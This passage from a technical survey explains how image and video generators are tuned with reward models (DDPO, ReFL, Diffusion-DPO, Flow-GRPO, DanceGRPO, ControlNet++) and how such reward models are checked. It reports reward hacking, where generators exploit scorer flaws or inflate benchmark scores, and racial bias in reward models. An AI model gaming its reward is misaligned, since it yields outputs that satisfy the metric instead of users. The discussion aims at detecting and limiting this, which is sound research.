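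Yang and colleagues saw two reward models with nearly equal accuracy fail in different ways. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 were trained on the same data and scored 77.6% and 76.9% on the HPD v3 test set. They used each to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the outputs every 60 steps. With DiT-Reward, the reward kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Reward hacking was visible in both runs by about step 1,020. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards heavy saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and faces that didn't belong in the scene. Averaged over training, GPT-5 rated the HPSv3-tuned model at 7.18, slightly below the base model's 7.29, and the DiT-Reward-tuned model at 7.41. The study had only one run per reward model and no human judges.

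A more direct test is to tune the same generator with two reward models and ask people which results they prefer. *HPSv3++* (2026) did this with Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, and its 12 annotators preferred the images from the HPSv3++-tuned model to those from the HPSv3-tuned model in 77.5% of comparisons. Developers can also track scores that aren't used in training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes a generator on a text reader's score while tracking GenEval, HPSv3 and another reward model. If only the text reader's score improves, the paper treats this as a sign of reward hacking.

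### Whether the score depends on the prompt

An ordinary test pair has one prompt and two images, so a reward model can often pick the preferred image by appearance alone. Su and colleagues instead kept the image fixed and changed the prompt. A reward model passes if it scores the image higher with a true caption than with a false one, such as one that gives the wrong count or reverses two objects' positions.

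PickScore averages 63.8% on eight tests of this kind, HPSv2 66.3%, ImageReward 68.5% and HPSv3 76.5%. Plain CLIP averages 68.2%, so preference training appears to have made PickScore and HPSv2 slightly worse at recognizing what an image shows. On one test of spatial relations, PickScore gets 50.6%, no better than guessing.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no preference training, scores 89.4%. Su and colleagues describe it as the model that HPSv3 started from and attribute the 13-point difference to preference training. But Ma, Shui and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier version, so some of the gap could come from the difference between the two Qwen versions. Su and colleagues' own training runs provide better evidence. When they trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's pairs, its score on these tests fell. Limiting how much of the network could change reduced the drop only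 a little.

The loss explains how this can happen. Su and colleagues split the score into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how the image fits the prompt:

r(image, prompt) = looks(image) + match(image, prompt)

A reward model trained to compare two images for the same prompt can lower its loss by learning which images are attractive, because attractiveness contributes to the difference in scores. If it instead compares two prompts for the same image, attractiveness adds equally to both scores and cancels, so the model can learn only from how well the image matches each prompt.

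They therefore added 37,444 pairs of the second kind, made from existing question-answering data, to about 120,000 ordinary ones. The resulting reward model gets 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, about the same as HPSv3. When it chose the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, its choices scored 78.1% on GenEval, compared with 75.7% for those of the next-best reward model.

### Checks before use

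A developer can run four checks on a reward model before tuning with it, ideally on outputs from the generator it will tune.

1. Measure accuracy separately for each kind of request. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) does this for spatial relations, with 365 human-checked pairs in which one image comes from the correct prompt and the other from an altered one. An overall average can hide weak areas. In the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), judges get only 47–66% on prompts from WISE, a test of world knowledge. For video, *Omni-Reward* (2025) points to a benchmark that covers visual quality, motion and match to the text.

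2. Count the ties among outputs for the same prompt. If every output gets the same score, the generator has nothing to learn from, and checkers tie often: Hong and colleagues' detector gave equal scores to 143 of 202 pairs in which only one image was visibly deformed. For scorers that rarely tie, check whether the gaps are larger than the change from a trivial edit, such as recompressing the file.

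3. Swap the prompt and see whether the score falls. Start with an unrelated prompt, then change one detail, such as "four cats" to "five cats". A score that drops for the unrelated prompt but not for the changed count responds to the subject of the picture but can't teach the generator to count.

4. Test for known biases with images that differ in one respect. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used matched sets of pictures in which mainly the person's apparent race or gender changes. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people when the prompt was positive, and the other way round when it was negative. The researchers then adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the score, using prompts that didn't mention race. With HPS or ImageReward as the score, a classifier labelled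 more than 80% of the images that had first shown Black people as showing White people.

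## Choosing how the reward changes the generator

After a reward model passes its checks, a developer must choose how its scores will change the generator. The choice affects which rewards are usable, how much compute tuning takes and how quickly the generator starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers developed four main methods in the early years of this work. Most research since 2025 builds on one of them, policy gradients, in a form called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

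### The shared objective

Write p_base(x|c) for the base model's probability of producing output x from prompt c, and p(x|c) for the tuned model's. Most methods try, exactly or approximately, to maximise

average of r(x,c) over the tuned model's outputs − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

This is the penalised goal introduced earlier, with the penalty's weight now written β. The KL term is the average of ln(p/p_base) over the tuned model's outputs. The earlier formula for the best possible answer follows in a few lines. Define

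p*(x|c) = p_base(x|c) · e^(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β ln(p*/p_base) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r turns the whole objective into

β ln Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Tuning can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best tuned model is therefore p*.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to spell a sign FISH or FSIH, and the correct picture scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the odds of the correct spelling become e² to 1, or 88% to 12%. With β = 0.5, they become e⁴ to 1, or 98% to 2%. If sunny pictures score 2 points higher because labellers prefer them, the odds shift towards sunshine by the same factor, even when the user asked for rain.

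The KL penalty only weakly protects the range of outputs. If the tuned model keeps a fraction m of the base model's outputs in their original proportions and never produces the rest, the KL divergence is ln(1/m). The penalty is therefore 0.69β for losing half of the outputs and 4.6β for losing 99% of them. With β = 0.5, a gain of 2.3 reward points would offset the penalty for losing 99%.

### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

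The simplest route reuses the loss that trained the base model. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. Generate pictures for a set of prompts and score them.
2. Train the generator on its own pictures, multiplying each picture's loss by a weight that grows with its reward, such as e^(r/β).
3. Generate new pictures with the updated model and repeat.

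The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues is a single round of this. A cruder version gives a weight of 1 to every picture that scores above a threshold and discards the rest.

With exponential weights and β = 1, the FISH picture counts 7.4 times as much as the FSIH one, the same ratio as in p*. The method would reach the optimum if the denoising loss measured each picture's log-probability, but the loss measures only a bound on it. Black and colleagues therefore conclude that the procedure optimizes the reward very approximately.

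A single round also trains on a fixed set of the base model's pictures, so the reward model never scores the tuned model's pictures. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) suggest in *DPOK* that this is why such tuning often leaves pictures oversaturated. One remedy they derive is to add a constant to every picture's weight. Two pictures with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 have weights in the ratio 1 to 4. Adding 1 to each weight makes the ratio 1 to 1.5, so training stays closer to plain imitation of the base model.

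### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Black et al. and Fan et al. independently treated denoising as a series of decisions. Each decision turns the current noisy picture into a slightly cleaner one, and the reward comes only after the last decision.

This helps because the probability of a whole picture is impractical to calculate, while the probability of one step is easy. The network predicts an average next picture μ, and the sampler adds random noise of a known size σ, so

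ln p(next | current, prompt) = −‖next − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Black and colleagues call their method DDPO. It changes the generator's parameters in the direction

reward × sum over all steps of ∇ ln p(next | current, prompt)

where ∇ stands for the direction that raises the quantity fastest. At each step, the random noise has pushed the picture slightly away from the network's prediction. If the finished picture earns a positive reward, training moves the predictions towards where the noise happened to push them, and a negative reward moves them away.

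The reward in this formula doesn't have to be a neural network. One of DDPO's test rewards was the picture's file size after JPEG compression. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't easily request it. Another reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of the picture matched the prompt.

The basic formula allows only one update per batch of pictures, because it is valid only for pictures made by the current model. To reuse a batch, DDPO multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits how far that ratio can move. In DPOK, Fan and colleagues add a KL penalty at every denoising step. They prove that these per-step divergences add up to at least the divergence between the finished pictures, so keeping the sum small also limits how far the final outputs drift.

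*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as unstable beyond small datasets, giving fewer than 100 prompts as an example. Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once, so 100 can't be a strict limit, but even 398 prompts cover little of the variety of requests a public image generator receives.

### Back-propagating the reward's gradient

If the reward model is a neural network, a developer can use back-propagation to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then continue back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. Each picture then provides a direction of improvement for every pixel, whereas a policy gradient uses one number for the whole picture.

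Back-propagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because the computer must keep each step's intermediate results until the calculation is finished. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients partly for this reason, and warn that the long calculation can also become numerically unstable. ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, needs much less memory. It stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished picture directly and back-propagates through that step alone. DRaFT back-propagates through the whole sequence or, to save memory, only its last few steps. Late steps mostly settle detail, so these shortened calculations probably do less to correct the number of objects in a picture than their texture.

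Many checker rewards won't work with training that follows the reward's gradient. An object count, for example, jumps from four to five, so it has no useful gradient. Following the gradient can also quickly lead a generator to a reward model's errors. If a faint texture raises the score by mistake, the gradient can point towards that texture from a picture that doesn't contain it. A method that learns only from finished samples has to produce the texture by chance first.

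### Learning directly from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the equation r = β ln(p*/p_base) + β ln Z, which lets a developer treat any tuned model as the optimum for some implied reward. Putting that implied reward into the pairwise loss gives

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(p(winner)/p_base(winner)) − ln(p(loser)/p_base(loser)) ] )

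The Z terms cancel because both outputs answer the same prompt. For diffusion models the probabilities are still impractical to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO replaces them with denoising errors. It adds noise to the winner and the loser, has the tuned and base models each guess the noise, and defines

gain = base model's squared error − tuned model's squared error

The loss depends only on the difference between the winner's gain and the loser's, and it falls as that difference grows. It can therefore fall even when the model gets worse at reconstructing both pictures. Suppose the tuned model's error rises from 0.10 to 0.11 on the winner and from 0.10 to 0.15 on the loser. The gains are −0.01 and −0.05, so the difference grows from 0 to 0.04 and the loss falls.

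A generator trained on fixed pairs also can't learn anything that is missing from all of their pictures, such as correct spelling. Developers can avoid this limit by generating new pairs during training and using a reward model to pick the winners, but then they need the reward model again.

### How Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO work

GRPO became popular for training language models on mathematics and coding. In 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Flow-GRPO*) and Xue and colleagues adapted it to image generators, including those that use flow matching.

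Flow matching usually uses a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise determines every later step. But a policy gradient needs several possible next steps with known probabilities, so that training can make the better ones more likely. Both teams therefore add randomness to the sampler.

In Flow-GRPO's notation, t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished picture), and the network predicts v, the direction from picture to noise. For a step of length Δ, the two samplers are

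deterministic: next = x − v·Δ

random: next = x − v·Δ − (σ²/2t)·n·Δ + σ√Δ·z

Here z is fresh random noise and n = x + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. The last term adds noise, and the term before it removes some of the estimated noise to compensate. With small enough steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. Training with the random sampler should therefore also improve the deterministic one that people use afterwards.

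The amount of random noise needs tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues set the noise level to σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)) and found that a = 0.7 worked well. At a = 0.1, the generator explored too little and learned slowly. Far too much noise degraded the images until every reward was zero.

Flow-GRPO then repeats these steps:

1. Generate 24 pictures for one prompt with the random sampler. Training uses 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which makes it over four times faster. The pictures look rough, but the reward model can still rank them.
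2. Score the finished pictures and convert each score into a group-relative advantage, A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
3. For every denoising step, calculate ρ, the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the picture.
4. Update the generator to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL, where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated limits.

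If ε = 0.2, for example, the objective stops improving once a step's ratio rises above 1.2 for a picture with A = 1.34, or falls below 0.8 for one with A = −1.34. The minimum matters when an update has moved the ratio the wrong way. If the ratio for the picture with A = −1.34 has risen to 1.5, the formula uses −2.01 instead of the clipped −1.61, so training keeps pushing the ratio down.

Clipping limits how much the generator changes on each batch, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the base model. With the random sampler, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions the tuned and base models predict, so it is easy to calculate.

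### What the advantages do to small gaps

Here are the advantages for two groups of four pictures:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.705 | 0.005 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The scores of the pictures in the second group differ by at most 0.01, but the group still produces a full-sized update, because the average squared advantage in a group is always 1 unless all the scores are equal.

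Normalising also weakens the KL penalty for such groups. Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by the standard deviation. Relative to the original scores, the penalty is therefore about 45 times weaker in the second group than in the first. This means the penalty restrains training least where the reward model gives the pictures nearly equal scores. To reduce this problem, Pref-GRPO replaces each picture's score with the fraction of pairwise comparisons it wins.

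Flow-GRPO's checkers give partial credit, which avoids many of the tied scores that would leave the generator with nothing to learn. An image with five cats instead of the requested four earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For lettering, the checker divides the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text by the text's length, then subtracts the result from 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues took this measure from the technical report on ByteDance's image generator Seedream 2.0.

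### Where the two methods differ

DanceGRPO starts every picture in a group from the same noise, so differences in score come only from the randomness added during denoising. Xue and colleagues report that separate starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. To save computation, they also train on a random 60% of the denoising steps. Training on only the noisiest 30% gave much of the improvement but ended up worse than training on all the steps.

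When DanceGRPO combines several rewards, it calculates an advantage for each reward and adds the advantages. Adding the raw scores would let the reward with the widest scale dominate. But with this method, a reward that hardly separates the pictures gets as much influence as one that separates them clearly.

The choice of reward greatly affected compliance. Xue and colleagues tuned FLUX, a strong open image model, on the aesthetic reward HPSv2.1 alone. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added a CLIP reward for how well the picture matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 reached 0.343 and GenEval rose to 0.687. On the much weaker Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521. One plausible reason is that weak generators often draw malformed objects, so making the objects look better also makes them recognisable, while FLUX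 had less room for this kind of improvement.

The two teams disagree about whether the KL penalty matters. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it and leave it out by default. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval with or without the penalty, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it.

The difference may come from the rewards. When Liu, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but different starting noise produced nearly identical images. DanceGRPO's image experiments also used general scorers such as HPSv2.1 and CLIP, and its main results come from reward scores, GenEval and human preferences, none of which would reveal a loss of variety.

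### One score for many steps

Both methods give every denoising step the same advantage, even though early steps settle the layout and late steps settle the texture. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) explains that broad shapes emerge from the noise first because they hold most of a natural image's energy, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. If an early step gives a cat the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, the high final score reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

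*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often this happens. On 400 prompts, the researchers compared steps from different runs using a model trained to judge unfinished pictures. They found that 37% of the steps it judged better came from the run with the worse final picture, and 44% of the steps it judged worse came from the run with the better one. The paper rounds this up to "approximately half". These figures are a rough guide, because the judge comes from a line of work whose step-by-step estimates the paper itself criticises as biased.

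**Scoring each step.** Savani and colleagues use five quick deterministic steps to estimate the finished picture from each intermediate state, then score that estimate. A generation step's credit is the change in score between the estimates before and after it. If four successive estimates score 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70, the three steps between them get credits of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.30, which add up to the total improvement of 0.40. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same credit.

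In experiments, stepwise credit learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached a higher reward in three of four settings. With PickScore as the reward and the usual sampling settings, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.68, and stepwise credit raised it to 0.71. Without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation, both methods reached 0.60.

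GCPO, by Luo and colleagues, still uses only the final score as the reward, but it groups neighbouring steps into chunks when the picture is changing in a similar way across them. Every step in a chunk gets the same probability ratio, the geometric mean of the individual ratios, which reduces the disturbance from a single wrongly credited step. For example, two steps with ratios of 1.3 and 0.8 both get 1.02.

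GCPO's gains over DanceGRPO are small. Tuning FLUX on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score from 13.80 to 15.08 with DanceGRPO and to 15.24 with GCPO. Using fixed-length chunks gave scores from 15.08, the same as DanceGRPO, to 15.17. In a study with 40 prompts, people chose one of two GCPO versions over DanceGRPO 72.5% of the time, but random choice among the three would have given 67%.

An optional setting in GCPO concentrates training on the early, noisy steps. It raised HPSv3 further, to 15.37, but lowered GenEval from 0.69 to 0.67 when the researchers tuned FLUX on CLIP. In one published failure with this setting, the picture generated from a prompt for a woman in dark brown capris and black loafers left out the loafers and only partly showed the capris.

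*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys several branching methods, which split one unfinished picture into multiple continuations. The continuations share everything up to the split, so differences in their average scores must come from what happened after it. Sharing the early steps also saves computation.

**Separating objectives.** A spelling reward and a composition reward may depend on different steps of generation. Liu, He and Li report that Multi-GRPO branches at several points and calculates advantages separately for each reward before combining them. Luo and colleagues suggest using different reward models for the noisy and nearly finished stages, but leave this to future work.

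Some newer methods avoid the step-by-step calculation. One of them, AWM, multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by each picture's advantage. This brings back reward-weighted fine-tuning, with new pictures every round and negative weights for below-average ones. Liu, He and Li list three methods without step-by-step policy gradients as training roughly 20 to 25 times faster than earlier ones.

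DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in 1,000 training steps. The starting score is probably low because the test ran without guidance. Savani and colleagues measured the same base model at 0.28 without guidance and 0.63 with it.

### Choosing a route

Companies that release generators were slower than researchers to adopt policy gradients. Xue and colleagues, many of whom work at ByteDance, the developer of Seedream, wrote in May 2025 that production models relied mostly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods were unstable at scale. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, was trained with a relative of DPO. This may have changed, since Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers following Flow-GRPO by March 2026.

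Xue and colleagues also compared several methods by tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise its HPSv2.1 score, which started at 0.239. DPO reached 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. These figures measure only how much each method raised the score it was training on, so they don't show which tuned model best followed its prompts. A method that barely raises the score also has less opportunity to exploit the score's flaws.

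Fresh samples seem to matter as much as the training formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with DPO, reward-weighted training and training on the best picture in each group. Flow-GRPO performed best. DPO came second when it regularly generated new pairs, but did worse when all its pairs came from the original base model. Generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute, however. Flow-GRPO used 24 high-end graphics processors, and DanceGRPO used 32 for FLUX and 64 for text-to-video.

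The table sets out the trade-offs. Its ratings for reward hacking are based on how the methods work, because none of these comparisons measured reward hacking across all four routes.

| Route | Reward it can use | Memory | Training pictures | Exposure to reward hacking | Good choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | Any score | Low | The generator's own, in one or more rounds | Fairly low in a single round, which mostly imitates base-model outputs | The developer wants a simple first attempt |
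| Policy gradients, including GRPO | Any score, including checkers | Moderate, but each update needs many pictures | Fresh | High in long runs, especially without a KL penalty | A tool can check the requirement |
| Back-propagation (ReFL, DRaFT) | Differentiable reward models only | High, unless it covers only a few steps | Fresh | Highest, because the gradient can point straight at the reward model's errors | The reward model is reliable and the run is short |
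| Preference pairs (Diffusion-DPO) | None needed | Moderate, with a copy of the base model for comparison | Usually fixed pairs | Lower, with no separate score to exploit, though labellers' biases carry over | The developer has many trustworthy comparisons |

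## What improves: following prompts and structural inputs

Reward tuning has improved control most where a program can check whether the output meets the request. In the best-documented case, Flow-GRPO (Liu, Liu and colleagues) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, in separate runs for composition, lettering and human preference.

### Three runs with Flow-GRPO

In the composition run, GenEval's own checking program provided the reward. The researchers generated training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that also appeared in the test, including those that differed only in the order of two objects. To focus on the base model's weak points, they used seven prompts about position and five about counting for every one about colour alone.

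| GenEval category | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Right colour on the right object | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

For lettering, every prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 of these prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92, but near misses earn partial credit, so 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of the signs were right.

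In the preference run, the reward was PickScore, and its average rose from 21.72 to 23.31. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size implies that people would choose the higher-scoring image about 83% of the time. This is the reward model's prediction, which the study didn't test with people.

Liu, Liu and colleagues ran each task with and without the KL penalty. They then generated images for DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, and scored them with several automatic judges:

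| Reward | KL penalty | Score on its own task | Image quality | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Composition | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Composition | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |
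| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |

For composition and lettering, the penalty barely reduced performance on the task itself and prevented most of the damage elsewhere, but it slowed training. The researchers also report that stopping an unpenalised run early does not achieve the same result.

The judges' scores for the PickScore run look good with or without the penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the judges. The judges also score one image at a time, so they can't detect the loss of variety that appeared without the penalty.

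### When the benchmark supplies the reward

A GenEval score of 0.95 shows that the tuned model can satisfy GenEval's detector on new prompts. People might accept fewer than 95% of the images, because training can exploit any mistake the detector makes consistently. The score also leaves out anything the detector doesn't measure. Both composition runs reached 0.95, although the images from one had badly deteriorated.

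The comparison with GPT-4o, which scored 0.84, is also weaker than it looks. GenEval may have marked some of GPT-4o's correct images as failures, a kind of error that Kamath and colleagues found, whereas Flow-GRPO had trained its model on the outputs of GenEval's detector.

Further tests show that the gains extend beyond the training prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a version of the model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. They also trained the model to draw two, three or four objects and then asked it for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so counting carried over only partly. Both tests are in GenEval's style, so they do more to rule out memorised objects and numbers than to rule out a flaw in the detector.

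T2I-CompBench++ is a more independent test than GenEval because it uses different objects and relationships. On it, the composition-tuned model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations (such as left and right) rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and its counting score rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Colour and shape scores rose by about 0.04 each, while texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The model therefore also improved outside GenEval, but mostly by less, and mainly in the skills that the reward measured.

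### Training on coloured shapes

Another way to avoid the overlap is to train on pictures that look nothing like the benchmark. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". Their checker is ordinary code with no neural network. It separates the image by colour, treats each connected patch as an object, and classifies its outline as a circle, square or triangle. It can then compare counts, sizes and positions.

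For "left of", the code averages each group's horizontal position and passes the image if the gap is large enough. A smaller gap in the correct direction earns partial credit. The program first lays out a scene and then writes a prompt using only facts true of it, so every prompt is possible.

Li, Han and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 100,000 easy tasks of this kind. Its accuracy on their own shape benchmark rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. When the training tasks were as hard as the test, it rose to 46.6%. The best open model they tested without such training, FLUX.2-dev, scored 19.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 86.9%. The tuned model's lead over FLUX.2-dev is weak evidence of general ability, since FLUX.2-dev had not trained on shapes.

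Results on ordinary prompts are more informative. The study also tuned the same base model with other rewards, which makes it possible to see what each one improves:

| Training reward | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 |
| Text reader | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 |
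| Five rewards together | 0.739 | 0.342 | 0.856 |

(The five are GenEval, GenEval 2, the text reader, PickScore and UnifiedReward.)

Training on GenEval 2's reward raised the GenEval 2 score by 0.217 but the GenEval score by only 0.072. Training on the text reader's reward roughly doubled the lettering score but barely improved composition. Reporting only the benchmark that supplied the reward therefore makes the improvement look much broader than it is.

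Training on the coloured shapes raised GenEval scores more than training with GenEval 2's reward did, even though that reward's prompts name real objects. The advantage came mainly from position and counting. Lettering also improved by 0.111, although the training images contained no letters.

People also preferred the shape-trained model to the base model 71.6% of the time on 160 ordinary prompts. However, its average aesthetic score was slightly lower, and in one published example it drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading. Adding GenEval 2's reward brought the shading back.

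Training on easy scenes helped the model meet single requirements more than combinations of them. On tasks harder than those in its training set, it closed 79% of the gap to a model trained on hard scenes when scored with partial credit for counts, but only 55% when every count in a picture had to be right. Reward training meant to help with long requests therefore probably has to include crowded scenes.

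Researchers are also building checkers for ordinary prompts. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces a checker for spatial relations and reports that it evaluates them better than existing reward models without harming overall image quality.

### Long passages of text

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Omni*, used a composite reward to train a generator for images that need whole paragraphs of correct lettering, such as posters and menus. X-Omni is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model that generates each image as a sequence of codes, which a diffusion model then turns into a picture.

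The composite reward combines HPSv2, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model's score for how well the image matches the prompt, and the accuracy measured by two text readers. The training set had 180,000 prompts: 80,000 from Midjourney users, 50,000 that call for text in the image, and 50,000 descriptions of natural images. Training took only 200 steps, with 16 images per prompt.

| Model | Long English text | Long Chinese text |
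|---|---|---|
| X-Omni | 0.900 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.956 | 0.619 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.607 | 0.005 |

These scores come from LongText-Bench, a set of 160 prompts that Geng and colleagues wrote themselves. In Chinese, Seedream 3.0 scores higher than X-Omni in their table, although they claim that X-Omni beats all other models by a large margin. On DPG-Bench, which tests complex instructions, X-Omni scored 87.65 and GPT-4o 86.23. On GenEval, X-Omni scored 0.83 with prompt rewriting, about the same as FLUX.1-dev.

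Reinforcement learning's contribution is harder to isolate because the tables list only the finished model. Training curves show improvements in lettering, aesthetics and instruction following. The average reward also rose above the reward the earlier model got when the researchers kept only the best of several images.

Part of that improvement may have come from fixing a mismatch between the language model and the diffusion model. The researchers had trained the two separately before reinforcement learning, so the language model's codes didn't quite match what the diffusion model could use. The lettering gain also can't be credited to the text readers alone, because they were only one part of the reward. The text-reader run by Li, Han and colleagues is clearer evidence of their effect, although its prompts ask for much shorter text.

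### ControlNet++: comparing the output with the input

Structural inputs suit automatic checking because the user has already supplied the right answer. In *ControlNet++*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this reward. They tuned ControlNet, an add-on network that lets Stable Diffusion follow inputs such as depth maps, and left the image model unchanged.

Suppose the input is a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as wall, bed, floor and so on. Training repeats these steps:

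1. Take a photograph that has a known map and add a little noise to it.
2. Have the generator remove the noise in one step, guided by the map.
3. Use a segmentation model to extract a new map from the result.
4. Compare the two maps pixel by pixel and back-propagate the difference into ControlNet.

Starting from a lightly noised photograph saves memory because training back-propagates through one denoising step, which takes 6.8 gigabytes per image, instead of 50, which would take about 340. Training also included the ordinary denoising loss, because using the map comparison alone severely distorted the images.

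| Input | Measure | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | Model that scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map (ADE20K) | Overlap, % | 32.55 | 43.64 | Different from the reward model |
| Segmentation map (COCO-Stuff) | Overlap, % | 27.46 | 34.56 | Different |
| Depth map | Error (lower is better) | 35.90 | 28.32 | Different |
| Line art | Similarity | 0.705 | 0.840 | Same |
| Soft edges | Similarity | 0.762 | 0.810 | Same |
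| Hard edges | F1 score, % | 34.65 | 37.04 | Same |

The segmentation and depth results are the most convincing because a separate, stronger model scored them. Real photographs score only 50.7 on the ADE20K test, so ControlNet++ closed about 60% of the gap between ControlNet and real images. The edge results are less convincing because the detector used in training also scored them, as happens with GenEval scores after training on GenEval's detector.

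Two other tests rely less on automatic scores. When 20 people chose among four methods, they picked ControlNet++ as the best match to the segmentation map 76.8% of the time and ControlNet 16.7%. Their votes on image quality were split almost evenly. The researchers also trained a new segmentation model on generated pictures, with the original maps as labels. It scored 1.19 points higher when trained on pictures from ControlNet++ than on pictures from ControlNet, which is expected if the ControlNet++ pictures match their maps more closely.

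The accuracy of the reward model was critical. With the weakest of three segmentation models as the reward, overlap fell to 31.96, slightly below that of ControlNet without reward training.

Control through the text prompt may have weakened slightly. An automatic score for how well the image matches the text fell slightly in five of the six tests, though human votes on this question were nearly even. When the prompt contradicted the segmentation map, ControlNet++ followed the map. This suits users who consider the map the more deliberate instruction, but the reward sets that priority without the user's input.

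### Camera paths and other inputs

Li, Yang and colleagues left human poses to future work, partly because pose estimators contain steps with no usable gradient. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they need only a score. They could also be used for layouts, with a score based on how well the boxes an object detector finds match those the user drew.

*Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a video generator, CamVerse, to follow a desired camera path. A 3D reconstruction model estimates how the camera moved in the generated video and in a reference video with the desired path. The method scales the two paths to match, cuts them into short segments, and compares the movement and rotation within each, ignoring segments where the reconstruction is unreliable. GRPO then uses each segment's score separately,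 so the generator can be rewarded for an accurate camera turn at the end of a clip despite a mistake at the start.

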